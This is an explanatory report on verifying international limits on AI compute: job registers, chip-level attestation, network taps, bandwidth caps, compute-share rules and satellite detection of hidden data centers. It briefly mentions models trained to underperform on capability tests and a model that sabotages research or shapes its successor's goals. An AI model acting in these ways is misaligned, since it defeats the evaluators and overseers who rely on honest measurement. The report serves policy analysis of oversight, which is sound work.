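Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a register in which companies enter the chip type, chip-hours, model and purpose of each job. They argue that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. This might be enough for their own scheme, which limits the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable (from 66% to 20% in their example). It would not be enough for the treaty, because if 6%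 of the hours at the example site went unexplained, the owner could use them to do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice what DeepSeek-V3 took to train.

### Memory, links and type of work

Memory limits the size of the model a group of chips can hold. A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per weight and fits on thirteen H100s. At 4 bits, it fits on seven. Training takes several times as much memory, because the chips must also store corrections to the weights. Inspectors can read memory capacity from a chip's specifications, but the memory needed for a given capability falls as developers learn to use shorter numbers and smaller models.

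Memory speed often determines how fast a model can answer. Analysts usually track it by looking at high-bandwidth memory, a separate component mounted beside the processor. Groq's inference chip would score zero on this measure because its memory is inside the processor, yet that memory moves 150 terabytes a second, more than ten times the rate of Nvidia's B200.

Inspectors can examine the cables and switches that link chips into one machine, or attach devices to measure the traffic between them. Training usually needs very fast links because the chips must repeatedly combine their results, whereas a finished model only has to receive questions and send answers. Faster chips need faster links to be fully used, so better chips alone would not weaken a limit on link speed, but training methods that need less communication would.

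The most important thing for inspectors to measure is the type of work the computers are doing, which is also the hardest to observe. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Chip efficiency does not directly affect this measurement, since a faster chip does not change whether a job is training. Even with a complete record of jobs, inspectors would still have to decide which ones count as restricted research.

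### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods, or "layers", for checking what large data centers do. Three rely on technology and three on people. The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

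The first layer uses security features built into the chips:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only software with an approved digital signature.
3. While the chip runs, the software records which code, data and model it is using.
4. The chip signs the record, and a protected computer compares it with what the owner declared.

Monitoring built into the chip could give the most detailed view of its work. But China would have to trust that American chips had no hidden back door, and the United States would have to trust the same of Chinese chips. Engineers would need a way to scan a finished chip and check it against its published design. States might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

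The second layer puts a network tap, a device that copies data, on the links between chips. Both sides would first examine the device. Analysts would then check whether the traffic matched the declared work, preferably on a small computer cluster that both sides had secured. One contributor to the discussion of *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* ("ии" is Russian for AI) says the owner should not be able to predict which link the inspectors will sample, or when. The same contributor would verify inference first and rely on later audits of the models until methods for verifying training are ready.

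A more ambitious version attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

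In the third layer, inspectors repeat part of the declared work on trusted computers to check whether the declared jobs are real. They also use sensors that measure physical quantities such as power to check whether those jobs account for everything the chips did. A cheating owner might declare a deliberately inefficient program and use the spare capacity for something else. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently each job could have run, as well as tests for code written to fool the check. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved problems.

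The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use these with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, but other countries would struggle to check their claims.

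The second and third layers may be less independent than they appear, because both would probably need computer clusters that rival states can trust. Nobody has yet built one that has passed a test of that trust. If one side secretly controlled the cluster, both layers might fail together.

### Limiting the links

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on the links between chips as especially promising. Inspectors would let chips communicate quickly within a small group but only slowly with anything outside it. In its example, a group of 128 chips has enough outside bandwidth to send the text a model writes, but not enough to exchange the data that training requires.

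A rough calculation shows why this could work. If the group writes 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, it needs to send 0.4 megabytes a second. In the simplest form of training across several groups, each group must regularly share a correction for every weight, which comes to two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights in 16-bit numbers. Even if inspectors allowed ten times the bandwidth that inference requires, one exchange would take almost six days, and training takes thousands of exchanges.

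Inspectors would need access to the building and continuing surveillance to make sure nobody added a cable, but they would not need to see any code. The equipment they would need is close to what already exists.

The MIRI report warns that algorithmic progress and advances in distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, could weaken verification. Another limit is that each group of chips can train a model on its own. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s could do 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days and would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ after about seven and a half months. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, a group of this size could match the model in the earlier 90-day example after five years, or after about three and a half if it also received newer chips. Inspectors could make the groups smaller, but groups that are too small can't run large models for lawful customers.

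Another gap is that inference can contribute to training. In distillation, a permitted model generates synthetic data to train another model, and that data is small enough to send over a slow connection. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, much of the computation is inference used to make the attempts. The MIRI report concentrates on pre-training but acknowledges that future agreements may have to cover inference and post-training too.

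### What people have built

By mid-2026, engineers were testing parts of these systems on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the hardware engineering firm is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that compares a model's recorded output with a second computation of the same output. Exact comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different numerical results each time it runs on the same input. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been erased.

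The other project belongs to Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The test is therefore more informative than a demonstration by the developer alone, although one research cluster is very different from a data center run by a hostile government.

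In August 2026 IFP, an American policy institute, wrote that barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical verification of AI, even on optimistic counts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, but the program also covered related subjects such as formal verification. According to IFP, none of the main technologies is mature, and most of the promising ones don't yet have working prototypes. Equipment is one obstacle, because a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes perhaps tens of millions.

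*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. The forecast deserves some weight because it assumes that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Plan A allows only one or two years to prepare its equipment, although its inspectors could count chips in the meantime.

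As of December 2026, a treaty would have to start without most of these tools. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would then allow the data centers to reopen. IFP is similarly concerned that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

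### Secrecy

A state may have to reveal information that makes it less secure in order to prove that it complies. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political problem for some AI agreements. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI on secret material, and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses.

Choosing what to measure involves a trade-off between information and secrecy. A power meter reveals few secrets but provides little information about what the chips are doing. Inspectors who could read all the code and data would know far more, but they could also steal a valuable model or learn military plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but such access may be what a government is least willing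 to give.

Harack and colleagues propose keeping sensitive information from the inspectors. Narrow-purpose devices in each data center would collect evidence, and a separate data center that both sides had checked would analyze it without disclosing the contents. The confidential computing features of recent Nvidia chips, which protect data while the chip is using it, already allow something similar on a limited scale for less sensitive work. Highly sensitive work would require much larger investments in security.

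Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that under Plan A, the chips would eventually have software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Either government could then disrupt the other's economy, and perhaps its armed forces if they depended on the same data centers. Baker and colleagues advise caution about monitoring tools that also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This requirement protects against abuse but might let a violator block the response.

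### How the work grows

Inspectors' workload at declared sites depends on several things that grow at different rates, including the number of chips and their speed. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing speed of leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5× a year, about 1.6× from additional chips and 1.6× from faster ones. If this continued for five years, inspectors at a leading site would have about ten times as many chips to count. The site would do almost 100 times as many operations per second, so the number of chips per unit of compute would fall by almost 90%.

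| What determines the work | Examples | Growth at leading sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Counting, attaching devices | 1.6× a year |
| Total operations | Checking records against a fixed FLOP limit | 2.5× a year |
| Number of sites | Guards, cameras, visits | Depends on how far the consortium concentrates chips |
| Number of chip designs | Looking for back doors, calibrating sensors | Rises with each new design |

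The worldwide stock of AI chips has probably grown faster than these sites. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of shipped AI chips grew 4.1× a year. If bandwidth per chip rose by about 1.6× a year, the number of chips rose by roughly 2.6×. A consortium that controlled the chip factories could slow this growth and keep the number of sites low by licensing a few large ones.

Sampling keeps the checking of records manageable. Suppose that a share f of the records at a site is false and that inspectors recognise every false record they examine. The number of random samples they need for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

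n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

which is about 3 / f when f is small. The size of the site does not appear in the formula. If a violation requires 1% of the site's chip-hours, as in the earlier example, about 300 samples are enough, whether the site has a thousand records or a billion.

As a site grows, a fixed FLOP limit becomes a smaller share of its capacity. After five years of growth at 2.5× a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take only about 0.01% of the site's capacity, and inspectors would need roughly 30,000 samples to detect it. Those samples would still be the same proportion of the site's total work, so the amount of checking would grow only as fast as the industry. Under a fixed capability ceiling, with algorithms improving by 3× a year, the number of samples would have to grow by about 7.5× a year, and checking would take a growing share of the site's compute.

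People would have to do the rest of the work, and some of it would grow if new chip designs came out faster. They would have to search each new design for back doors and estimate how much power each kind of job should use on it.

Alexander guesses in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, but says he does not know. He also says the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by 30% a year. If both figures are right, the rules would offset about one or two months of normal price decline.

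## Can limits on research be checked by counting compute?

If auditors can read an AI company's internal records, compute accounts could show roughly how much of its computing goes to research. But a fixed cap on that share would not by itself hold the pace of research steady, because the same share of compute supports more research every year. If officials lowered the cap to compensate, it would eventually be smaller than the error in the accounts.

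### Why research is harder to limit than training

A large training run is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Research consists mostly of smaller jobs, but together these use more compute than the final run, as Ostrovsky's figures showed. A limit on large runs would therefore leave most research unrestricted.

Continued research would also weaken the limit on training. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang". If a regime delays training runs while researchers keep improving their methods, the unused improvements pile up. Progress could then jump when somebody approves a run, and other countries could steal the methods in the meantime.

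AI experiments can use very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10¹⁸ operations in each of theirs, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed can do in about 42 minutes. MIRI's draft treaty would not require a report even for a run 10,000 times as large. But the same experiments suggested that some improvements have their full effect only at large scale. If so, a developer limited to small tests would probably miss some of them.

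Some ideas need almost no compute. The AI Futures Project expects that even if a company had to use all its compute to serve customers, its staff would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

Inference makes the boundary harder to draw, because a finished model can write training data, program experiments and interpret the results. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that extra compute therefore provides more AI researchers as well as more experiments in parallel. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The data are not public. The same essay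 cites the writer Ramez Naam, who interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research. If METR is right, a rule that counted only training compute would miss most of what has sped up research.

### Rules on compute shares and model age

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published several options for slowing American companies, in *How to pace the US frontier*. It would use broadly similar rules internationally. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies spend all their compute on outside customers. Three other rules would let research continue more slowly:

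| Rule | Suggested level | What an auditor must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute for outside customers | 70% | Whether the work is really for outsiders, and whether the company trains on any of it |
| Minimum share for published safety research | 25% | What ran on this compute, and whether the company published the code and results |
| Minimum age of models used in AI research | 9 months | Which model did each job, and whether the job counts as AI research |

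The customer share lets companies keep earning money while they do less research. But work done for outsiders can become training data, so companies would have to agree not to train on customers' data or on internal records of customer use, and not to buy data that AI systems had generated elsewhere. Auditors would need about as much access as a privileged employee. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

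If companies must devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, regulators have to distinguish it from capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. That is hard because much research does both, and a company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish the research done with this compute. A company that used the compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so.

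But full publication would discourage companies from testing their most advanced systems, because the code would reveal how those systems work. The proposal therefore lets companies withhold some details with an auditor's approval. In an international regime, publication would also give any improvements to people running hidden sites. The share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise only if the research proved useful for safety.

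Together, the two minimum shares leave 5% of compute for capabilities research. In its model, the AI Futures Project assumed that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share is 10%.

The model-age rule limits the quality of the AI systems that do research, but not how many copies a company runs. It would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress under this rule is faster than under the compute shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones. The rule has more effect if AI speeds up research a lot, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to oppose it.

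Auditors would still have to count compute under an age rule. Lifland points out that they would have to make sure that no newer model was running on chips they could not see, and that the company was not using models deployed outside it for research.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean judged a cap on research compute to be about as good as an age rule or slightly better. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had argued for restricting companies' internal use of new models instead. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a restriction on models has more effect later. They also discuss a "freeze", which would forbid using any model above a fixed capability level in AI research. Under an age rule, by contrast, the permitted models keep improving, nine months behind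 the newest ones.

### Keeping accounts of compute

Dean and Larsen's November proposal is the most detailed plan for producing the figures that these rules need. It has five steps:

1. The company logs every job in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. The log includes the chip type, the user, the model and the data, and whether the output of a model feeds into training. For research jobs, it also records which AI agent started the job and which agents the job started.
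2. The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and estimate how much compute stood idle.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
5. An outside auditor checks the disclosure and reports any discrepancies that remain.

The conversion in the second step can greatly change research's measured share of a company's computing. Suppose half of a company's chips are old and half are five times as fast. If research used all the fast chips and none of the old ones, it would take 50% of the chip-hours but 83% of the computing. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that others can check them.

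Their example company moves most of its research compute to customers and safety:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%.

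#### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all toward the limit, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. A broad definition leaves fewer gaps, but it makes some safety research compete with ordinary development for the same limited share of compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies this as a general difficulty in counting development compute, since the method must be hard to game without discouraging companies from managing risks.

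Classifying jobs takes more work as they grow in number and variety, not as they use more electricity. A training run is one entry in the log whether it draws 56 megawatts or 13. But if faster chips let a laboratory run three times as many experiments on the same power, there will be three times as many entries to classify. AI systems could sort the routine ones, while people classify new kinds of work and settle disputes.

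AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. This would save effort but work poorly against research spread over many small jobs. Dean and Larsen also propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute used by projects classified this way were really for capabilities work, and readers could recognise it, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would be 45% per disclosure, but it would rise over a year of repeated disclosures.

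#### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen's figure of about 6% applies to companies with strong reasons to cheat, and it assumes extra auditing because companies can game the basic scheme. They reached the figure by argument rather than by a trial. They published the plan quickly because they thought it was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any of its details.

The estimate is also part of a scheme for companies subject to a government's laws. Companies would first make the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law, and later through a channel with heavier penalties for false reporting, such as financial statements. Those penalties would not deter a government that was itself cheating. Lifland separates the task into checking that the visible compute is used as claimed and checking that there is no other compute. Records of declared sites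 help mainly with the first.

A 6% error matters more when the limit is lower. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that is allowed to use 20% for capabilities research and reports 20% might be using 26%, or 30% more than the limit. Under the August proposal, which allows only 5%, a company that reports 5% could be using 11%, more than twice the limit.

Six percent is also a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Six percent of that is 102,000, enough for three of the 90-day training runs in the earlier example at once.

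Outsiders could also catch a gross misstatement by comparing it with independent estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute each of the five largest developers uses for research and for inference. Company disclosures would still add a lot. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, companies have no legal duty to disclose most of the important information about automated AI research, and they release it selectively or not at all.

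### What a constant share allows

A company's compute grows while its permitted share stays the same. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* says that the compute of leading laboratories triples each year, through both better chips and more of them. Suppose a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents cuts its capabilities share from 66% to 20%, and its total then grows at that rate:

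| Years after the cut | Total H100-equivalents | Capabilities research at 20% | Share that would hold research compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 million | 340,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 5.1 million | 1.0 million | 6.7% |
| 2 | 15 million | 3.1 million | 2.2% |
| 3 | 46 million | 9.2 million | 0.7% |

After 13 months, the company would again be using 1.1 million H100-equivalents for capabilities research, as it did before the cut. The starting share in the example may be too high, since the same essay suggests that OpenAI now spends about half its compute on inference. If a company cut its research share from 50% to 20%, its research compute would return to its original level in ten months.

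A consortium that controlled the chip supply could slow this growth. If it kept the company's power supply constant, compute would grow only through more efficient chips, at 1.34× a year, and research would take about four years to regain its old level. But if algorithms still improved by 3× a year, the company would need only about ten months before it could do as much research on models of a given ability as it did before the cut.

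On a simple view, then, limiting research to a constant share of compute delays progress once, and then progress continues at the old pace. Each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed, so a company that gives up most of its research compute loses less time than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an IFP estimate that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, cutting research's share from 66% to 20% would delay a company by between five and six months.

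Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves, by a year, compared with seven months in the simple calculation. Part of the difference may come from feedback, since a company with less research compute also runs fewer AI researchers. Dean and Larsen think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable regime such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

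The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related weakness. Most of the extra time gained from a constant share comes at fairly low capability levels. The project would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety. It proposes that the government measure the capabilities of the best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares accordingly.

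Measuring what models can do would tie the limit to what officials want to control, but the measurements are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the test settings. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of it. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time as another possible measure. But a base model has not yet gone through post-training, so its perplexity would miss whatever that stage adds.

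Smaller shares also require more accurate accounts. To hold research compute constant in the example, officials would have to cut the share from 20% to less than 6% in just over a year, or in about four years with a fixed power supply. The error in the accounts could then be larger than all the research compute the company was allowed. Auditors would have to reduce their error as fast as the company's total compute grew, even if the company did no more research than before.

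Limiting research to a small share of compute also leaves a large reserve that companies could switch to research. A company limited to 5% could increase its research compute up to 20-fold on the day the regime ended. The AI Futures Project worries that this could cause very rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement under which each side would lose its newest computers if the agreement collapsed.

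### Evidence and judgment

Even perfect accounts of compute use would show only what the machines had done. People would still have to decide whether a discrepancy was a clerical error or part of a secret project, and some might prefer the innocent explanation. Plan A describes ways its own regime could fail, including regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who underestimate the risks of what they approve. In those cases, people ignore or misread accurate monitoring results.

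Governments would also have to choose how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable rather than seismology, which could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Governments would have to make a similar judgment about a 6% error in compute accounts, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could always call the error too high.

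Auditors may have an incentive to be lenient. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares proposed AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could switch to another agency if one refused the top rating. Scholl was criticising a plan for private safety certification, but compute auditors would have the same incentive if companies could choose and pay them.

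The AI Futures Project replies that compute shares leave less to judgment than the alternatives. It considers direct limits on risk better in principle, but they would depend on assessors' opinions, and nobody could prove that an assessor was biased. It is easier to establish that compute was used for a forbidden purpose, so corruption is easier to catch. A percentage that applies to every company would also be harder for a government to use against one it disliked. Dean and Larsen add that making directors liable for false disclosures would give them a reason to investigate their own staff.

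This reply is stronger for counting GPU-hours than for classifying them. An official who wanted to excuse a company could accept its description of a borderline project as safety research, and the totals would still add up. In an international regime, the United States and China would also have to agree on who makes these decisions, which the AI Futures Project expects to be harder than appointing auditors in one country.

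## How small a hidden data center could be found?

With public methods, monitors could probably find a hidden data center of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner hadn't tried to disguise it. If the owner had, monitors might miss even a site ten times as large. As chips become more efficient, more computing fits into a building that looks ordinary, so satellites and electricity records will miss larger amounts of compute every year. Efficiency gains don't make sales records less useful, but those records currently leave too many chips unaccounted for.

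The figure of 10,000 comes from two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked at what size each method of enforcing an AI agreement stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

1. Prevent escape: make sure that nobody misuses the chips in monitored facilities.
2. Prevent uncontrolled acquisition: make sure that every new chip goes into a monitored facility.
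3. Detect hidden capacity: find the existing chips that nobody declared.

They expect inspections at monitored facilities to remain possible however little compute a violation needs, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut the power as a last resort. Controlling new chips should also remain possible, because so few companies make the essential parts. Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Small secret chip factories might become feasible one day, but they would be larger and easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

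Finding hidden capacity is the first monitoring task to fail, because a smaller site gives off weaker signs and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings.

If controls on new chips worked perfectly, monitors would have to search only once, when the agreement began. But they would need to look for sites that were still harmless then, because better algorithms could make those sites dangerous later. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, 1,000 hidden chips could do in about two years what 10,000 can do today, and 100 chips could do it in about four.

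Koopmanschap and Barten considered only specialised AI chips. They left consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research, along with legal obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### What satellites and electricity records reveal

Almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, and its cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes it from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment changes with the data center's size.

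A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws an estimated 10 megawatts. Its computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it also needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, though it may not be rare in absolute numbers because there are so many small buildings. For example, 3% of a million buildings is 30,000, and analysts would have to rule these out by the size and arrangement of their towers.

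A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents commonly uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units of the kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The paper rates three physical methods at four sizes. These are its ratings for a site whose owner isn't trying to hide it:

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What monitors need |
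|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nobody's permission |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Help from power companies |

If the owner is hiding the site, all three methods work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and fail at 10,000. Others add little to a search. Monitors can sometimes detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from the machinery, but they need sensors near the site, so they must already suspect it. The data traffic most typical of training stays inside the building.

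The evidence that satellite images can't reveal data centers smaller than about 10 megawatts is limited. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centers in such images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, drawing between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. The analysis shows that people can find sites of 10 megawatts, but not whether they could find smaller ones with more effort, which intelligence agencies may already be able to do.

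Analysts also have to decide what counts as one site. Epoch AI, which catalogs large AI data centers from satellite images and permits, groups buildings with the same owner or operator if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart. Its catalog could therefore count two 8-megawatt buildings as one 16-megawatt data center, even though each building would be too small to detect by satellite.

#### Comparing the floor with proposed limits

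Whether a detection floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents is low enough depends on what the agreement forbids. MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten also list the limits in *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. Both set limits in FLOP/s, which can be converted to H100-equivalents at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100.

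| Proposal | Cluster that needs monitoring or a license | Cluster that is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | No limit on speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Satellites could help enforce the two bans, at least against owners who didn't try to hide their data centers. The limits in the middle column are all too low for satellites to check. The treaty's limit is more than 600 times smaller than the smallest size satellites could detect, so its inspectors would depend almost entirely on records and informants.

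### How efficiency moves the floor

Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent. The figure for the training site in the earlier example was 1.75 kilowatts because it included cooling and all other equipment. At 1.4 kilowatts, roughly midway between the two, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 14 megawatts today.

Suppose satellites can always find a site of 10 megawatts and never a smaller one. If efficiency improves by 1.34× a year, the floor stays in the same place in megawatts but rises in compute:

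| Years from now | Power drawn by 10,000 H100-equivalents | Compute that fits into 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 MW | 7,100 H100-equivalents |
| 1 | 10.4 MW | 9,600 |
| 3 | 5.8 MW | 17,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 MW | 31,000 |
| 10 | 0.75 MW | 133,000 |

At 1.4× a year, the 14 megawatts would fall to 2.6 after five years.

A site just under the detection floor would already be useful to a violator. Running at 40% of peak speed, its 7,100 H100s would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four days and reach 10²⁶, the size of recent leading training runs, in about 13 months. In five years, new chips in the same 10-megawatt building could complete the larger run in about 95 days. If algorithms had also improved by 3× a year, those chips could train an equally capable model in less than ten hours.

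The table's figures for each year apply only to chips made in that year. Chips hidden when the agreement begins never become more efficient, so a site that holds them keeps drawing the same power. If inspectors controlled all later production, the satellite floor would stop rising on the day the agreement took effect. After that, only better algorithms would make the hidden sites more dangerous. This is a reason to begin early, because if the agreement began in five years instead of now, hidden sites would have about four times as much compute for the same power.

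### False alarms

A detection method that works on one building may be useless in a search of a whole country. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, a range they thought was probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 1 megawatt, but the lower figure should be 335, because the number above 10 megawatts could be that low.

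Nobody appears to have counted sites at 50 megawatts, 5 megawatts or 50 kilowatts. One can make a rough guess by taking the middle of each of Pilz and Heim's ranges and assuming that each tenfold drop in power multiplies the number of sites by the same factor.

| Power above | Data centers worldwide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | About 200 | Extrapolation |
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Pilz and Heim |
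| 5 MW | About 1,100 | Interpolation |
| 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Pilz and Heim |
| 50 kW | About 28,000 | Extrapolation |

The figures for large sites are probably out of date because of the construction boom since 2023. More importantly, a search would have to exclude other buildings as well as data centers. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, which would draw an average of 75 megawatts each at their estimated capacity. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also draw steady power at this level. To find data centers as small as 1 megawatt, monitors would also have to exclude hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses.

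Koopmanschap and Barten say that the United States has millions of electricity customers comparable to a 100-kilowatt data center. Their source is a government survey of building sizes rather than electricity use, so the number with a steady load of 100 kilowatts is probably much smaller, though even 100,000 would be a serious problem for monitoring.

If analysts wrongly flag 1% of the ordinary buildings they examine, 1,000 buildings that resemble the target would produce about ten false alarms, and inspectors could visit all ten. With 100,000 such buildings, there would be about 1,000 false alarms. The Soviet Union refused seven inspections a year in 1963, so a consortium could not assume that governments would accept 1,000.

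Monitors could reduce false alarms by searching only buildings flagged by two independent methods. If satellite images and electricity records each wrongly flag 1% of buildings, and their errors are unrelated, both would wrongly flag only one building in 10,000. Among 100,000 buildings, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to ten. However, if each method finds 80% of real hidden sites, both would flag only 64% of them, and that share would drop quickly for small sites because both signs get weaker as sites shrink. Monitors would have to choose between missing more hidden sites and searching more innocent buildings.

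Declarations would remove many candidates, since inspectors could cross off every registered data center. They would still have to rule out the other buildings.

### Following chips from the factory

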